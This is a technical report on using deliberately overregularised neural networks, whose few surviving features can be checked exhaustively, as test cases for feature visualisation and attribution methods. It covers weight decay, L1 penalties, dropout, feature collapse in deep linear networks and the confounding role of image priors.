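# Overregularised neural networks as test cases for feature visualisation methods

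## What overregularisation is and which tools it is used to test

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, and training sets those weights so that its outputs match known answers. Regularisation is anything added to training that discourages complicated solutions. Engineers use it because a network that fits its training examples too closely does badly on new ones. A network is overregularised when the regularisation is so strong that the network fits even its training examples worse than it could and comes to rely on fewer or simpler properties of its input.

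An overregularised network would fail as a product, but it may be useful in interpretability research, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Some interpretability tools draw pictures of what part of a network responds to, and others mark the pixels behind a decision. Researchers seldom have an independent answer to check these results against on an ordinary network. An overregularised network might provide one because it relies on very little. Few published experiments use overregularised networks for this purpose, so most of the evidence comes from related work.

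In this report, a unit is either one neuron or one channel of a convolutional layer. A channel is a group of neurons that together apply the same small filter at every position in the image. A feature is a property of the input that the network's output or one of its units responds to, such as a vertical edge or a patch of fur.

### The penalty on the network

Training with a penalty minimises a sum of two terms:

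$$L(w) + \lambda P(w)$$

The data loss $L$ measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the correct answers. The penalty $P$ increases with whatever the experimenter wants to reduce, and the penalty strength $\lambda$ sets how much weight $P$ has relative to $L$.

In weight decay, $P$ is half the sum of the squared weights. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay*, a textbook chapter, writes out what this does to one step of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$:

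$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

At each training step, weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one and then applies the gradient update from the data. This is equivalent to adding a squared penalty to the loss under plain gradient descent, but not in general. RStudio's tutorial *Overfit and underfit* calls the two mathematically the same without this restriction. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient by its own factor, $a_j$. With learning rate $\eta$ and regularisation strength $\lambda$, a squared penalty in the loss then multiplies weight $j$ by $1-\eta a_j\lambda$, while weight decay multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$. So two experimenters who both report $\lambda = 0.1$ may have penalised their networks quite differently.

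An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, not their squares as weight decay does. It pulls each weight towards zero with constant strength, while the pull of weight decay weakens as the weight shrinks. L1 penalties therefore drive many weights to exactly zero, whereas weight decay mostly leaves them small.

Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step, usually between a fifth and a half of a layer, so that the network cannot depend on one exact combination of units. All units stay on when the trained network runs. Dropout adds no term to the loss, so the fraction of dropped units takes the place of $\lambda$.

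Experimenters can also add random noise to the inputs, the weights or the activations during training. For a linear model with squared error the effect on the loss is easy to derive. If $\varepsilon$ is input noise with mean zero and variance $s^2$ in every coordinate, the expected loss on one example is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big] = \tfrac12\,(w\cdot x-y)^2 + \tfrac12\,s^2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

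so the noise acts exactly like weight decay with $\lambda = s^2$. In a network with several layers the match is looser, because small input noise there penalises the slope of the whole function and not the size of each weight.

Most experimenters do not penalise the biases, the constants that units add to their weighted inputs. *Regularization for Deep Learning*, another textbook chapter, warns that penalising them can cause significant underfitting. When the penalty is strong enough to remove every feature, the network collapses, meaning that its output no longer depends on the input. A collapsed network can still output the average answer if its biases are not penalised.

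### When a penalty is too strong

A network trained at some $\lambda$ is overregularised if the same network, trained in the same way with a weaker penalty, reaches higher accuracy on both the training data and the test data. Lower training accuracy alone is not enough, because almost any penalty lowers the fit to the training data a little, and in ordinary use it also improves results on new data.

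An example from Dive into Deep Learning shows how the strength of the penalty affects the loss. A model learns to predict a number from 200 inputs, using 300 training examples with a lot of random noise in the answers. A model with the true weights has an expected loss of 0.5, and one that ignores the inputs and outputs a constant has 1.5. Without a penalty, the model overfits: its training loss drops to between 0.2 and 0.3, well below the loss with the true weights, while its loss on fresh data typically ends between 1.1 and 1.9. With $\lambda = 1/3$, the loss on fresh data settles between about 0.75 and 1.05. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the weights go to zero and the model collapses to the constant model, with a loss of 1.5.

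The overregularised models lie between the last two landmarks, where the loss rises with $\lambda$. In a rough calculation with unlimited data, the best penalised weights are the true weights divided by $1+\lambda$, and the expected loss is $0.5 + (\lambda/(1+\lambda))^2$, which is 1.06 at $\lambda = 3$ and 1.33 at $\lambda = 10$. At $\lambda = 10$ the model still uses its inputs, but only weakly, and it does worse than the model at $\lambda = 1/3$ on both training data and new data.

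Whether a given $\lambda$ is too strong depends on the problem. The textbook's 1/3 comes from the formula $\lambda = \sigma^2/(n\tau^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $n$ the number of examples and $\tau$ the typical size of the true weights. With 30,000 examples instead of 300, the formula gives 1/300, and a penalty of 1/3 would be a hundred times too strong. An experimenter therefore has to train the network at a range of strengths and see where both accuracies fall.

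RStudio's tutorial lists overregularisation as one of three causes of underfitting, along with a model that is not powerful enough and training that stops too soon. All three produce low accuracy on both training and test data, and they can be told apart by which change fixes the problem.

| Condition | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | high | well below training accuracy | stronger penalty or more data |
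| Overregularised | low | low | weaker penalty |
| Too little training | low | low | more steps at the same $\lambda$ |
| Too small a network | low | low | more units at the same $\lambda$ |
| Collapsed | that of a constant guess | that of a constant guess | much weaker penalty |

Of these, too little training is the hardest to distinguish from a strong penalty, because the two can produce nearly the same weights. In the linear example, stopping after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ from a start near zero resembles training to the end with $\lambda \approx 1/(\eta t)$. The unpenalised model did best after 30 to 45 steps of size 0.05, which corresponds to a penalty of 0.45 to 0.67. To attribute a result to the penalty, an experimenter must keep training until the network stops changing. The training loss used in the comparison must also exclude the penalty term, and for a network trained with dropout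 it must be measured again with every unit switched on.

### From noise to a picture

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) divides work on interpreting image networks into two main threads. Feature visualisation creates a new input that strongly activates a chosen unit or output. Attribution scores the parts of an existing input by how much they contributed to the output. Erhan and colleagues introduced the basic procedure for feature visualisation in 2009.

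1. Freeze the trained weights, choose a unit $i$, and fill an image $x$ with random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient of the unit's activation $a_i$ with respect to the pixels. For each pixel this gives the direction and the rate at which a small change would raise the activation.
3. Move all the pixels a little in that direction.
4. Apply an image prior, which is a constraint on the picture, for example by blurring it slightly.
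5. Go back to step 2, and stop once the activation passes a threshold or a set number of steps is over.

The procedure looks for the picture

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a_i(x) - R(x)\big)$$

where $R$ is a penalty on pictures that break the constraint. In practice many researchers replace $R$ with an operation $r$, such as a blur, and repeat the update $x \leftarrow r\big(x + \eta\,\partial a_i/\partial x\big)$. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, used this second form because some useful operations are not the gradient of any penalty.

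The method mostly fails without step 4. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) shows a picture made for the "bell pepper" output of an image classifier without a prior. The network classifies the picture as a bell pepper, but a person sees coloured static. Olah and colleagues trace part of the static to layers that skip positions as they scan the image, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

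Yosinski and colleagues tentatively offer another possible cause. In their networks, the first-layer filters for the finest detail had an average activation of 5.4, against 90 for the coarsest. The next layer may need larger weights to use the weak signals, and those weights then dominate the gradient passed back to the pixels. If so, the penalty on large weights in an overregularised network would shrink exactly these weights, and the pictures could come out smoother even where the network still uses the same features.

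Yosinski and colleagues tried four operations as priors: shrinking all pixel values, blurring, setting faint pixels to zero, and setting pixels to zero that contribute little to the activation. Each does harm when applied too strongly. Too much shrinking makes the optimisation fail, and setting too many pixels to zero, by either rule, makes the pictures harder to read. The team tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four, judging them by whether a person could recognise something in the pictures. This does not establish that the pictures match what the network does.

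Olah and colleagues sorted the priors by strength. Penalties on fine detail remove the static, but they also discourage real edges. Random shifts, rotations and rescalings between steps favour patterns that survive small movements. Learned priors, usually a second network trained to generate realistic images, give the most lifelike results, but it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the prior. Olah and colleagues regularised their own images fairly lightly. They ran 2,560 steps, encoded the image in a way that evens out coarse and fine detail, and at each step shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to five degrees and rescaled it by up to five per cent.

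That recipe is still in use. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies it to directions in a network's activations that stand for concepts such as "car" or "pool table". *SALVE* (2025) applies a similar recipe, which penalises large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels, to features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits activations into many parts, few of them active at once.

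Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, argues from this dependence on priors that people can grasp such a picture intuitively only after someone has regularised it. The image prior is therefore already an interpretation of the network, made before anyone looks at the picture. His argument is conceptual, with no experiment, but the bell pepper example supports it. The raw result was static, and later versions look like peppers only with constraints that people chose.

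### Two things called regularisation

The literature uses "regularisation" for both the penalty on the network and the prior on the image, and sometimes uses the same symbol for both. In *Dive into Deep Learning*, $\lambda$ multiplies a penalty on the weights. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), the formula for feature visualisation is $\arg\max_{x'} \mathcal{L}(x') - \lambda\mathcal{R}(x')$, where $\lambda$ multiplies a penalty on the image. A sentence such as "stronger regularisation gave simpler pictures" could therefore mean that the network changed or that only the visualisation did, and the two readings support opposite conclusions. From here on, "regularisation" and $\lambda$ refer only to the penalty on the network.

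Confusing regularisation of the network with regularisation of the visualisation can ruin a test. Suppose an experimenter trains one network with a weak penalty and another with a strong one, to test whether feature visualisation reveals that the second relies only on coarse shapes. The second network's pictures come out noisy, so the experimenter increases the blur until they look clean. The pictures now show coarse shapes and the tool seems to have passed, but that much blur would have produced coarse shapes from any network. Smoothing can also make the tool seem to fail. If the strongly penalised network relies on fine texture instead, a smoothing prior will remove that texture from the pictures, and the experimenter will blame the tool for missing it.

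Using the same image prior for every network is only a partial remedy, because the prior's relative strength depends on the scale of the activations. In a five-layer network of rectified units (which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise) with no biases, halving all the weights divides every activation in the last layer, and its gradient, by $2^5 = 32$. The network still ranks every pair of inputs as before, so it has the same features, but an image penalty $R$ with an unchanged coefficient now counts 32 times as much relative to the activation. Weight decay shrinks weights, so this will happen in overregularised networks. Dividing each gradient by its length before the step removes the difference in scale.

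A collapsed network makes a useful control here, since it has no features to show. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe visualisation as drawing pictures from a probability distribution. If $p(x)$ is the distribution of natural images and $s(x)$ the activation of the feature, they draw from

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

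where $\beta$ sets how strongly the activation counts and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. They built this to balance two known failures: chasing activation alone gives noise, and chasing natural-looking images alone gives generic pictures that ignore the feature. Put a collapsed network into the formula and $s(x)$ is the same constant for every image. The exponential cancels against $Z$, and $q$ equals $p$. The method would return convincing natural images from a network that responds to nothing, and every bit of content in them would come from the prior. With the plain gradient method and no prior, the gradient is zero and the starting noise never changes.

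### Attribution maps

An attribution map gives each part of an input a score meant to show how much that part contributed to the output. The simplest map uses the input gradient. For an output $y$ and a pixel $x_j$, the score is $|\partial y/\partial x_j|$, the rate at which the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. Feature visualisation computes the same gradient in step 2 but follows it to change the input, whereas here the experimenter computes it for a real image and displays it.

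A second method measures how much a unit's activation changes when one pixel is removed. Yosinski and colleagues define the contribution of pixel $j$ to unit $i$ as $|a_i(x)-a_i(x_{-j})|$, where $x_{-j}$ is the image $x$ with pixel $j$ set to zero. Computing this exactly takes one run of the network per pixel, so they approximate it by multiplying the pixel's value in each colour channel by the activation's gradient with respect to that value, then summing over the three channels. They used the scores to decide which pixels to clip while generating images, but they also work as an attribution map for a photograph.

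The plain gradient and value times gradient can give different results even for a network whose workings are fully known. Let the whole network be $y = 3x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and the input $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 10$. The plain gradient scores the inputs 3 and 0.1, so $x_1$ looks thirty times as important. Value times gradient scores them 0 and 1, attributing the whole output to $x_2$. Both results are correct, because the plain gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input, while value times gradient measures how much each input contributed to this output relative to an input of zeros. Anyone judging whether an attribution method is right has to decide beforehand which of these the map is supposed to show.

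Using zero as the replacement value is also a choice. Yosinski and colleagues had subtracted the average training image from their inputs, so zero meant an average pixel, whereas in a network that takes raw brightness it would mean a black one. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines how the choice of replacement value, or baseline, affects scores of explanation quality. It proposes using feature visualisation to generate a baseline image for which the input to the network's last layer is zero. In a test of these tools, however, that would mean using one tool to help score another.

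### Why few features make a tool easier to check

A visualisation can look right and still misrepresent what the network has learned. Nguyen and colleagues describe visualisations of the bell pepper unit, made with simple priors, in which several pieces of shiny green skin are scattered over the image. The network may never have learned the shape of a whole pepper and may respond only to the skin, or it may have learned the shape, and changing pixels one by one is a poor way to draw it. The image alone can't show which explanation is correct, so someone would have to test by other means whether the network uses the shape.

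Offert discusses a similar case, in which Gabriel Goh used a learned image generator to visualise a Yahoo classifier for pornographic images. The pictures that scored as least pornographic were full of hills and streams. Goh thought the negative training examples had probably included such landscapes, but outsiders could not check because Yahoo did not release the training data. The generator may also explain the scenery, since a network that has learned to generate natural photographs may well produce landscapes by default.

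Feature visualisations can be made to mislead. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built network circuits that make feature visualisation show arbitrary patterns. They knew the pictures were wrong because they had built the circuits themselves.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, checked visualisations of TRIBE v2, a model that predicts human brain responses to what a person sees and hears, against independent findings from neuroscience. They made pictures for seven visual brain regions using the same settings for each. From the early region V1 to the later V4, the patterns grew larger and more complex, as earlier brain research had established. Because the settings were the same, this progression cannot come from a prior adjusted region by region. However, the check relies on visual judgement, and it tests the tool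 and the brain model together, so a mismatch could have been the fault of either. The pictures optimised for a face-selective region also drove its predicted response about four times as high as a natural photograph of a face did, which Bladon and Bent interpret as a sign that the pictures are exaggerated stimuli rather than typical ones.

Overregularisation provides another way to get an independent answer, because it makes a network simple enough to examine exhaustively. An experimenter who suspects that a network uses $k$ features can remove every combination of them from the input and record the output under all $2^k$ conditions. Four features require 16 conditions, which can be tested in an afternoon, while thirty require more than a billion.

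A drop in accuracy shows that the network has lost something under a strong penalty, but not that only a few features remain. Four features might have survived, or four hundred might all have become weaker. The experimenter has to use a method other than the tool under test to measure what the network still uses.

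## What theory says strong penalties do to features

A strong penalty can remove features one after another or weaken them all together, depending on the kind of penalty and the number of layers it acts on. Linear networks, whose units only add up their weighted inputs, are simple enough that the outcome can be derived exactly. Several linear layers can compute only what a single layer can, because a product of matrices is itself a matrix. But the penalty applies to each layer's weights rather than to their product, so the number of layers still changes the result.

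Let the inputs $x$ be uncorrelated, with mean zero and unit variance, and let the correct answers be $y = Mx$ for some matrix $M$. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into

$$M = \sum_k s_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

For each $k$, the map computes how much of the pattern $v_k$ the input contains, multiplies that amount by the singular value $s_k$, and adds the result to the output along the direction $u_k$. The patterns $v_k$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of the $u_k$. Each $v_k$ is therefore a feature with strength $s_k$. The example has three features, with strengths 5, 2 and 0.5.

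The network computes $Wx$, where $W$ is the product of its weight matrices. With these inputs the expected data loss depends only on the difference between the two matrices:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Wx-Mx\rVert^2 = \tfrac12\sum_{ij}(W_{ij}-M_{ij})^2$$

Training minimises this plus $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared weights in all layers. For any given set of strengths, the fit is best when $W$ has the same input and output directions as $M$, so the problem splits into one minimisation per feature. Here $s$ is the feature's true strength and $p$ is its strength in the trained network.

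### One layer

With one layer, each feature contributes $\tfrac12(p-s)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}p^2$ to the loss. Setting the derivative $p-s+\lambda p$ to zero gives the same shrinkage as in the textbook example:

$$p = \frac{s}{1+\lambda}$$

As $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 6, the strengths of the three features fall from 2.5, 1 and 0.25 to about 0.71, 0.29 and 0.07. Their proportions stay the same, and no finite penalty removes a feature. Ziyin and Ueda (2022) prove in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* that this smoothness holds for linear regression in general, with no penalty strength at which the minimum loss or any of its derivatives jumps.

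### Two layers

With two layers, a feature passes through a first-layer weight $a$ and a second-layer weight $b$, so $p=ab$ and the penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2)$. Since $(|a|-|b|)^2$ can't be negative, $a^2+b^2$ is at least $2|ab|$, with equality when the two weights have the same size. The cheapest way to carry strength $p$ therefore costs $\lambda p$. Summed over all features, the penalty becomes $\lambda$ times the sum of the singular values of $W$, which mathematicians call the nuclear norm. (The hidden layer needs at least three units here, one for each feature.)

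Each feature now contributes $\tfrac12(p-s)^2+\lambda p$, with derivative $p-s+\lambda$. If $s$ is larger than $\lambda$, the derivative is zero at $p=s-\lambda$. Otherwise it is positive for every $p$ above zero, and the best choice is $p=0$. The result is soft-thresholding of the singular values:

$$p = \max(s-\lambda,\,0)$$

At $\lambda=1$ the three features have strengths 4, 1 and 0. At $\lambda=3$ the strengths are 2, 0 and 0, and at $\lambda=6$ they are all 0. The weakest feature disappears at $\lambda=0.5$, the next at $\lambda=2$ and the strongest at $\lambda=5$. The strengths reach exactly zero because $\lambda p$ acts on a feature's strength as an L1 penalty acts on a weight.

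A network that has dropped features can fit the data as well as one that has only shrunk them. The two-layer network at $\lambda=3$ uses only one of the three features and has a data loss of $\tfrac12(3^2+2^2+0.5^2)=6.625$. A one-layer network at $\lambda\approx2.06$ has the same data loss but uses all three features, each at about a third of its true strength.

*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) extends this picture to linear networks of any depth, with any number of inputs and outputs. As the penalty grows, the network loses singular directions one at a time, and the covariances of the training data determine the order. The exact results require unlimited data and covariance matrices that are aligned with each other. The matrices are always aligned when the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance.

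For networks with a single output number, Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, drop the assumption about the inputs. They allow a separate penalty strength for each of the two layers, $\gamma_w$ and $\gamma_u$, as well as random noise on the hidden units. The best solution has all weights at zero if and only if

$$\lVert \mathbb{E}[xy]\rVert^2 \le \gamma_u\gamma_w$$

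where $\mathbb{E}[xy]$ lists the average product of each input with the label. In the example's setting with one output, the length of $\mathbb{E}[xy]$ is exactly $s$, and equal penalties give $s\le\lambda$ again. Neither the width of the hidden layer nor the amount of noise enters the condition. Ziyin and colleagues call this the "overregularized regime", which is narrower than the usage here, since it covers only networks that have collapsed completely.

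### Three layers and sudden collapse

Take a chain of three single units with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$, so that $p=abc$. For a given product, the sum of squares is smallest when all three weights have the same size $t$. Then $p=t^3$ and the loss is

$$\tfrac12(t^3-s)^2+\tfrac{3\lambda}{2}t^2$$

A collapsed chain has $t=0$ and loss $s^2/2$. With $s=1$, the difference between the two is

$$\tfrac12t^6-t^3+\tfrac{3\lambda}{2}t^2 = t^2\Big(\tfrac12t^4-t+\tfrac{3\lambda}{2}\Big)$$

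The chain does better than collapse as long as the bracket is negative for some $t$. The part $\tfrac12t^4-t$ is lowest where $2t^3=1$, at $t\approx0.794$, where it equals $-\tfrac34t\approx-0.595$. The bracket's minimum therefore reaches zero at $\tfrac{3\lambda}{2}\approx0.595$, or $\lambda\approx0.397$. As $\lambda$ passes this value, the best strength $t^3$ drops from 0.5 straight to 0.

Repeating the same steps for a general $s$ shows that the jump occurs at $\lambda=(s/2)^{4/3}$, and that the feature always has half its true strength just before it disappears. Each feature in a full three-layer network follows this formula if the hidden layers are wide enough. In the example, the jumps occur at $\lambda \approx 0.16$, 1 and 3.39.

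| $\lambda$ | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 2, 0.5 | 5, 2, 0.5 | 5, 2, 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.5, 1, 0.25 | 4, 1, 0 | 4.39, then 1 or 0, then 0 |
| 3 | 1.25, 0.5, 0.125 | 2, 0, 0 | 2.90, 0, 0 |
| 6 | 0.71, 0.29, 0.07 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

At $\lambda=1$, the middle feature of the three-layer network is exactly at the point where its optimal strength jumps from 1 to 0, so both strengths give the same loss. In the row for $\lambda=3$, the penalty becomes more selective with depth. The strongest feature keeps 25% of its strength with one layer, 40% with two and 58% with three, while the other two features go from weak to absent.

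Ziyin and Ueda prove that, in general, linear networks with one output have a continuous transition with one hidden layer and an abrupt one with two or more. In their experiment, the network with one hidden layer collapsed gradually at a penalty of about 0.45, close to the theoretical value, and the one with two collapsed suddenly at roughly 0.15. The chain formula gives 0.14 for $s=0.45$, though it assumes unit-variance inputs and no noise in the hidden units. Ziyin and Ueda also propose avoiding collapse by penalising a higher power of the weights. In the three-layer chain, a penalty proportional to $t^4$ would be smaller near zero than the gain from fitting the data, which is proportional to $t^3$, so zero would never be the best solution.

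These results all describe the best solution, which training may not find. Setting the derivative of the chain's loss to zero gives $t=0$ or $t(1-t^3)=\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.3$ the second equation has solutions near $t=0.31$ and $t=0.87$. If all three weights start equal and below 0.31, gradient descent shrinks them to zero. If they start above it, their product settles at about 0.65, where the loss is lower than at zero. Ziyin and colleagues prove that with two or more hidden layers the all-zero network is a local minimum for any positive penalty. They also trained rectified and tanh networks with two hidden layers of 32 units on made-up tasks, using a standard random initialisation. When the link between inputs and labels was weak enough, the networks stayed at zero, while a linear regression still learned something.

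If an experimenter trains the chain with a weak penalty and then raises $\lambda$ slowly, the chain can also keep its nonzero solution well past the point where collapse has the lower loss, because that solution remains a local minimum until $\lambda\approx0.47$. So two networks with the same architecture, data and $\lambda$ can have different numbers of features, depending on where training started.

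Even so, a three-layer network in this setting can't settle on a weaker feature while a stronger one is missing. Suppose the active feature has strength $s_i$ and the missing one $s_k$. Small changes to the first and last layers can route the missing feature through the middle weight $t$ that the active one already uses. These changes lower the loss when $s_kt>t^4+\lambda$. At a solution, $t^4+\lambda$ equals $s_it$, so the condition becomes $s_k>s_i$. Training can get stuck with too few features, but they will be the strongest ones.

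### L1 penalties and dropout

An L1 penalty produces the same soft-thresholding with only one layer, but it acts on individual weights. If the true weight is $m$, minimising $\tfrac12(w-m)^2+\lambda|w|$ gives a weight of size $\max(|m|-\lambda,0)$. The two penalties have the same effect on a feature that follows a single input coordinate, but different effects on a feature spread over many coordinates.

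Suppose one feature has strength 5 and covers a hundred pixels evenly, which gives each pixel a weight of $5/\sqrt{100}=0.5$. A second feature has strength 1, lies on one pixel outside the first, and affects a different output. An L1 penalty with $\lambda=0.6$ removes the large feature and reduces the single pixel's weight to 0.4. Weight decay with $\lambda=0.6$ in a two-layer network reduces the features' strengths to 4.4 and 0.4. A strong L1 penalty on raw pixels therefore favours small, concentrated features, which makes it a poor choice for experiments where the network should rely on a broad shape.

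Dropout on the inputs behaves more like weight decay in a single layer. Suppose training sets each input to zero with probability $q$ and divides the surviving ones by $1-q$ to keep the average unchanged. This is random noise again, but its size now depends on the input. The expected loss on one example is

$$\tfrac12(w\cdot x-y)^2+\tfrac12\,\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j w_j^2x_j^2$$

Averaged over the data, input dropout in linear regression is weight decay with a separate strength $\lambda_j=\frac{q}{1-q}\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]$ for each input, where $q$ is the probability of dropping an input. With unit-variance inputs and $q=0.5$, it equals ordinary weight decay at $\lambda=1$, and every learned weight is half its true value.

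For uncorrelated inputs, dropout multiplies every weight by $1-q$, while weight decay shrinks the weights on low-variance inputs more than those on high-variance inputs. Weight decay multiplies the weight on an input of variance $v$ by $v/(v+\lambda)$. At $\lambda=1$, an input with variance 10 keeps 91% of its weight and one with variance 0.1 keeps 9%. In one layer, neither method sets any weight exactly to zero.

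Noise on hidden units has a different effect. Ziyin and colleagues show that when their two-layer network with one output has both noise and weight decay, every hidden unit makes the same contribution to the output at the best solution. All the units respond to the same direction in the input, up to sign. Feature visualisation should therefore produce one picture and perhaps its negative, however many units the layer has. If ten units gave ten different pictures, an experimenter would have reason to suspect that the tool was faulty or that training had not finished.

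### Layers with normalisation

Many modern networks, unlike those discussed so far, use batch normalisation, which lets all the weights into a unit shrink together without changing what the network computes. It takes each unit's weighted input, subtracts the average over the current batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. A trained scale and shift then set the range. If all the weights into a unit double, the average and standard deviation double too, so the result is unchanged.

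van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, works out what this does to the penalty. Multiplying the weights by $\alpha$ leaves the data loss unchanged and multiplies the penalty by $\alpha^2$. Training can therefore make the penalty as small as it likes by shrinking the weights, without simplifying the function at all. The same argument holds for weight normalisation, which divides by the length of the weight vector, and for layer normalisation if the whole weight matrix shrinks together.

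The penalty does have an effect, but on the speed of training. Because only the direction of the weight vector $w$ matters, a gradient step of a given length turns a short vector further than a long one, and shorter vectors also get larger gradients. Together these give an effective learning rate of $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$ under plain gradient descent, so halving the weights quadruples it. Gradient noise lengthens the weights while decay shortens them, and van Laarhoven calculates that they balance at a length proportional to $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$. The effective rate is then about $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. (His paper prints $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, but this doesn't follow from his own formula for the length, and it conflicts with his finding that the best learning rate is inversely proportional to $\lambda$.)

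He tested this with a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Settings with the same effective learning rate gave roughly the same test error. When he reset the weights to length one after every step, $\lambda$ had almost no effect except at very large values. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports supporting evidence from a 32-layer network on the hundred-class version of the dataset. Without weight decay, the effective learning rate fell by a factor of ten over the first 50 passes through the data. Weight decay kept the rate roughly constant between scheduled changes, which accounted for nearly all of the improvement on new data.

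An experimenter who raises $\lambda$ in a normalised network until accuracy drops may only have made the effective learning rate too high. The network would still count as overregularised, but there would be no reason to expect it to have fewer features. The safest course is to leave out the normalisation layers. Van Laarhoven notes that the penalty does still affect the output through the trained scales in the last layer, because no later normalisation can undo them. A strong enough penalty on those scales can still collapse the output.

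### Networks with rectified units

Theorems about networks with rectified units are weaker. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, study whether a network's first layer ignores inputs that are irrelevant to the answer. They state that, in both linear and rectified networks, any positive weight decay drives the first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs to zero exponentially fast, provided the learning rate is small enough for stable training. Without weight decay, this is not guaranteed.

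The proof is simple for an input that is zero in every training example, such as a corner pixel in a set of handwritten digits. The data never produce a gradient for its weights, so each step only multiplies them by $1-\eta\lambda$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, they halve about every 690 steps. Without weight decay, they stay at their random starting values. These random weights would show up as static in a feature visualisation, because the procedure uses the gradient to adjust those pixels too. Some of the static that weight decay removes may therefore come from pixels that never affected the network's output during training.

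For irrelevant inputs that do vary, the proof covers only linear networks. It counts an input as irrelevant if its average product with the label is zero, and it also requires irrelevant inputs to be uncorrelated with relevant ones. For rectified units, a zero average product is not enough. If $y=x^2$ and $x$ is symmetric around zero, the average of $xy$ is zero even though $x$ determines $y$ completely. Beneventano and colleagues therefore require the input to be irrelevant at every value of the relevant inputs. Even then, a rectified unit is active on only some examples, and the irrelevant input may happen to correlate with the remaining error on those examples. They acknowledge that the data gradient can then increase the input's weight, so the proof does not establish the general statement for rectified units.

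They also find that training on small random batches has a similar effect even without a penalty, and that the strength of this effect is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. A comparison across penalty strengths should therefore use the same batch size and learning rate, since otherwise the first layers may differ for reasons unrelated to $\lambda$.

Weight decay can also remove whole units. Najaf and Ongie (2025), in *Sampling Theory for Super-Resolution with Implicit Neural Representations*, study networks that store a single image: the input is a position and the output is the brightness there. A fixed first step turns the position into sine and cosine waves, and one hidden layer of rectified units follows. Unit $i$ has incoming weights $w_i$ and an outgoing weight $a_i$. Dividing $a_i$ by a positive number and multiplying $w_i$ by the same number leaves the output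 unchanged, just as in the two-layer linear network. By the same inequality, weight decay amounts to a penalty on

$$\sum_i |a_i|\,\lVert w_i\rVert$$

This is an L1 penalty with one term per unit, so it tends to leave few units active. Najaf and Ongie prove the equivalence for networks that fit their measurements exactly, which corresponds to $\lambda$ close to zero. But the rescaling never changes the output, so the argument also holds when the fit is imperfect. Their two main theorems, on when training recovers the true image, are much narrower because they require an exact fit, modified forms of weight decay, and an image that a small network of this type can produce.

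Their experiments come closer to overregularisation. They fitted networks with 500 hidden units to an artificial brain scan at several penalty strengths. Without a penalty, the units varied widely in size, and the four largest looked random. As $\lambda$ increased, most units shrank towards zero and the few large ones came to resemble the final image. Too strong a penalty made the reconstruction overly smooth. No theorem predicts the resemblance, but it makes sense that a unit that produces most of the output has to look like it.

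These networks take only a position as input, so an experimenter can see exactly what a unit does by plotting its response at every point, without optimisation or an image prior. An image classifier has thousands of input dimensions, so a full plot is impossible, and the brain-scan experiment provides little evidence about what a classifier's surviving units would look like.

It is partly an empirical question whether the abrupt collapse of deep linear networks carries over to nonlinear ones. Ziyin and colleagues argue that a fully connected network with smooth units such as tanh is close to linear when its weights are near zero, which is where collapse happens. Rectified units have a kink at zero, and when the researchers compared a rectified network with a linear one, the losses matched on one side only. They also trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with increasing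 weight decay. Its performance fell to the level of a constant guess, while a linear model's never did. The standard version of ResNet18 contains batch normalisation, so its collapse may have come from the last layer or from unstable training rather than from a gradual loss of features.

### Which feature survives

In the three-feature example, the strength $s_k$ is the average product of $v_k\cdot x$ and $u_k\cdot y$, which is the covariance between a pattern in the input and a part of the label. The thresholds compare $\lambda$ only with $s_k$, so the last feature to survive is the one with the largest covariance with the label in the training data, even if it is unrelated to what the label means. If the feature of strength 5 is a photographer's watermark and the feature of strength 2 is the shape of the animal, a two-layer network at $\lambda=3$ relies on the watermark alone, and a tool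 that highlights the watermark is correct.

Covariance also depends on scale. If two patterns predict a class equally well but one varies twice as much across the images, that one has twice the covariance with the label. A large, high-contrast background can therefore outlast a small object that predicts the label just as well.

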